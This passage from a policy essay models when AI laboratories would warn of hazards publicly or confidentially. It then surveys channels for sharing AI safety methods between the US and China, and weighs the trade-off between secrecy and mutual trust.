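Haotian Ding's model of safety warnings also includes a channel that the rival can't see. A laboratory with proof of a hazard can publish a warning, report confidentially to defenders or stay silent. Confidential reports reach fewer defenders, so each one cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, compared with 3 for a published warning. In the example where a laboratory gains 4 from publishing, it gains 3.75 from reporting confidentially.

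Adding the confidential channel lowers B's chance of speeding up after a public warning from 60.61 to 8.33 percent. It also makes the overall cut in accident risk more than six times as large, raising it from 0.0244 to 0.1593 percentage points.

An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but it avoids the risk of losing 3 if B speeds up. Confidential and public reporting are equally good for it when B's chance of speeding up is 0.25/3, or 8.33 percent. If B sped up more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and B would stop speeding up in response. If B sped up less often, every advanced laboratory that reported would do so publicly, and B would gain by speeding up every time. B still believes there is a 60 percent chance that a public warning comes from an advanced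 laboratory, as it did without the confidential channel.

More laboratories also come forward. Of 1,000 laboratories with proof of a hazard, about 212 published when publishing was the only option. With both channels, about 245 publish and another 72 report confidentially. Each public warning now lowers the risk of an accident by about 2.7 points on average instead of 0.6, because B rarely speeds up in response. On the same figures, a confidential channel alone would lower the overall risk by 0.125 points, so the two channels work better together.

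Laboratories will use the confidential channel only if it is nearly as rewarding as the public one. In this example, none would use it if a confidential report were worth less than about 2.18. A government that rewards reporting should therefore reward both kinds equally. The gap in value between them would then stay at 0.25, so a larger reward wouldn't make B more likely to speed up after a public warning.

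The model assumes that nothing leaks from the confidential channel. A leak would be especially damaging because only advanced laboratories use the channel, so B would know at once that the sender was advanced.

In the model, A can tell defenders about a hazard without telling B. A state that gives its rival a safety method can't do this, because the rival is the recipient. If only B can make B's agents safer, A has to get the method to B in some way.

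A can protect B without B noticing only when the flaw is in a component they share. Suppose A's agent finds a flaw in a navigation program that both armies use. A can tell the company that maintains the program, which repairs the flaw and sends everyone an update. B's drones become safer, and B doesn't learn who found the flaw. But a test for B's own agents has to go to B, and an intermediary can at most hide where it came from.

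### Which channels exist?

By late 2026 several kinds of organisation could carry safety methods between the United States and China, but there is no public record of any of them doing so with a sensitive test.

Government AI safety and security institutes are the most obvious candidates, since their staff already test advanced models. In January 2025 the American institute was trying to build a global network of such bodies, according to RAND. China had no official national counterpart, although several Chinese organisations did similar work. The institutes' clearest successes have been with allies and companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite a joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes as an example. In 2024 the British institute helped Anthropic try an early version of the double-blind test, using GPT-2, an old model, and only five rows of a biology dataset.

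Singapore's institute is a plausible intermediary because it has now taken part in the more advanced pilot and Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. However, it took part as an evaluator of an American model, and holding secrets for two rivals would be much harder.

Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts, are better suited to sharing principles. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has produced several consensus statements. A professor's suggestion at such a meeting reveals less than a government's offer, because the professor may know nothing about secret systems and can't speak for the state. For the same reasons, the professor can't supply a military test or promise another one next year.

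Ordinary academic work may be the most routine channel for sharing. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers and had kept that position, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. Another joint paper gives a government little reason to suspect a breakthrough, but researchers can publish only what their employers and governments allow.

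Early-warning schemes would be closer to the channel in Haotian Ding's model. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), whom Ding cites, proposed institutions through which AI developers could make coordinated, confidential disclosures. Such a scheme could alert defenders at home without informing a foreign rival. If the coordinating body later passed a warning to China, it could leave out the laboratory's name, but Chinese analysts would still know that the warning came from one of the few American laboratories that are plausible sources.

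Bessent wants a direct US-China channel so that each government can quickly alert the other when one of its own AI models is involved in a serious incident. In mid-November, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the governments use the channel only in emergencies, every message will be a strong signal. They could weaken that signal by exchanging a short report each month, even when there is little to say.

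In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking". Regular meetings would also let officials raise safety methods without having to explain the timing. But each government may want to attend partly to learn about the other's progress, a reason former American officials openly gave for the talks. If the talks revealed much less, they might lose some political support.

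### The price of revealing less

The measures that hide A's capability also make it harder for B to trust A's gift. If A removes its results, B can't tell whether the method worked on a modern system. If an intermediary removes A's name, B can't judge the source, and A gets no credit for generosity. In Kydd's account, A can reassure B only if B sees that A has taken a risk to cooperate, so a pooled, anonymous contribution may be useful to B without making B less hostile.

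Secrecy can also undermine an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh showed that competitors are more tempted to cheat when they can hide their progress for longer. If A designs every exchange to conceal its progress, B can't tell whether A is keeping the agreement.

The two sides can reduce this conflict by deciding separately what each exchange is for. A could send B a drone test every January but leave out A's own images, error rates and pass marks. If they had also agreed to limit the size of their training runs, inspectors could regularly check each side's computing power. B would then learn the one fact about A's progress it needed to enforce the agreement, but not which camouflage defeats A's drones.
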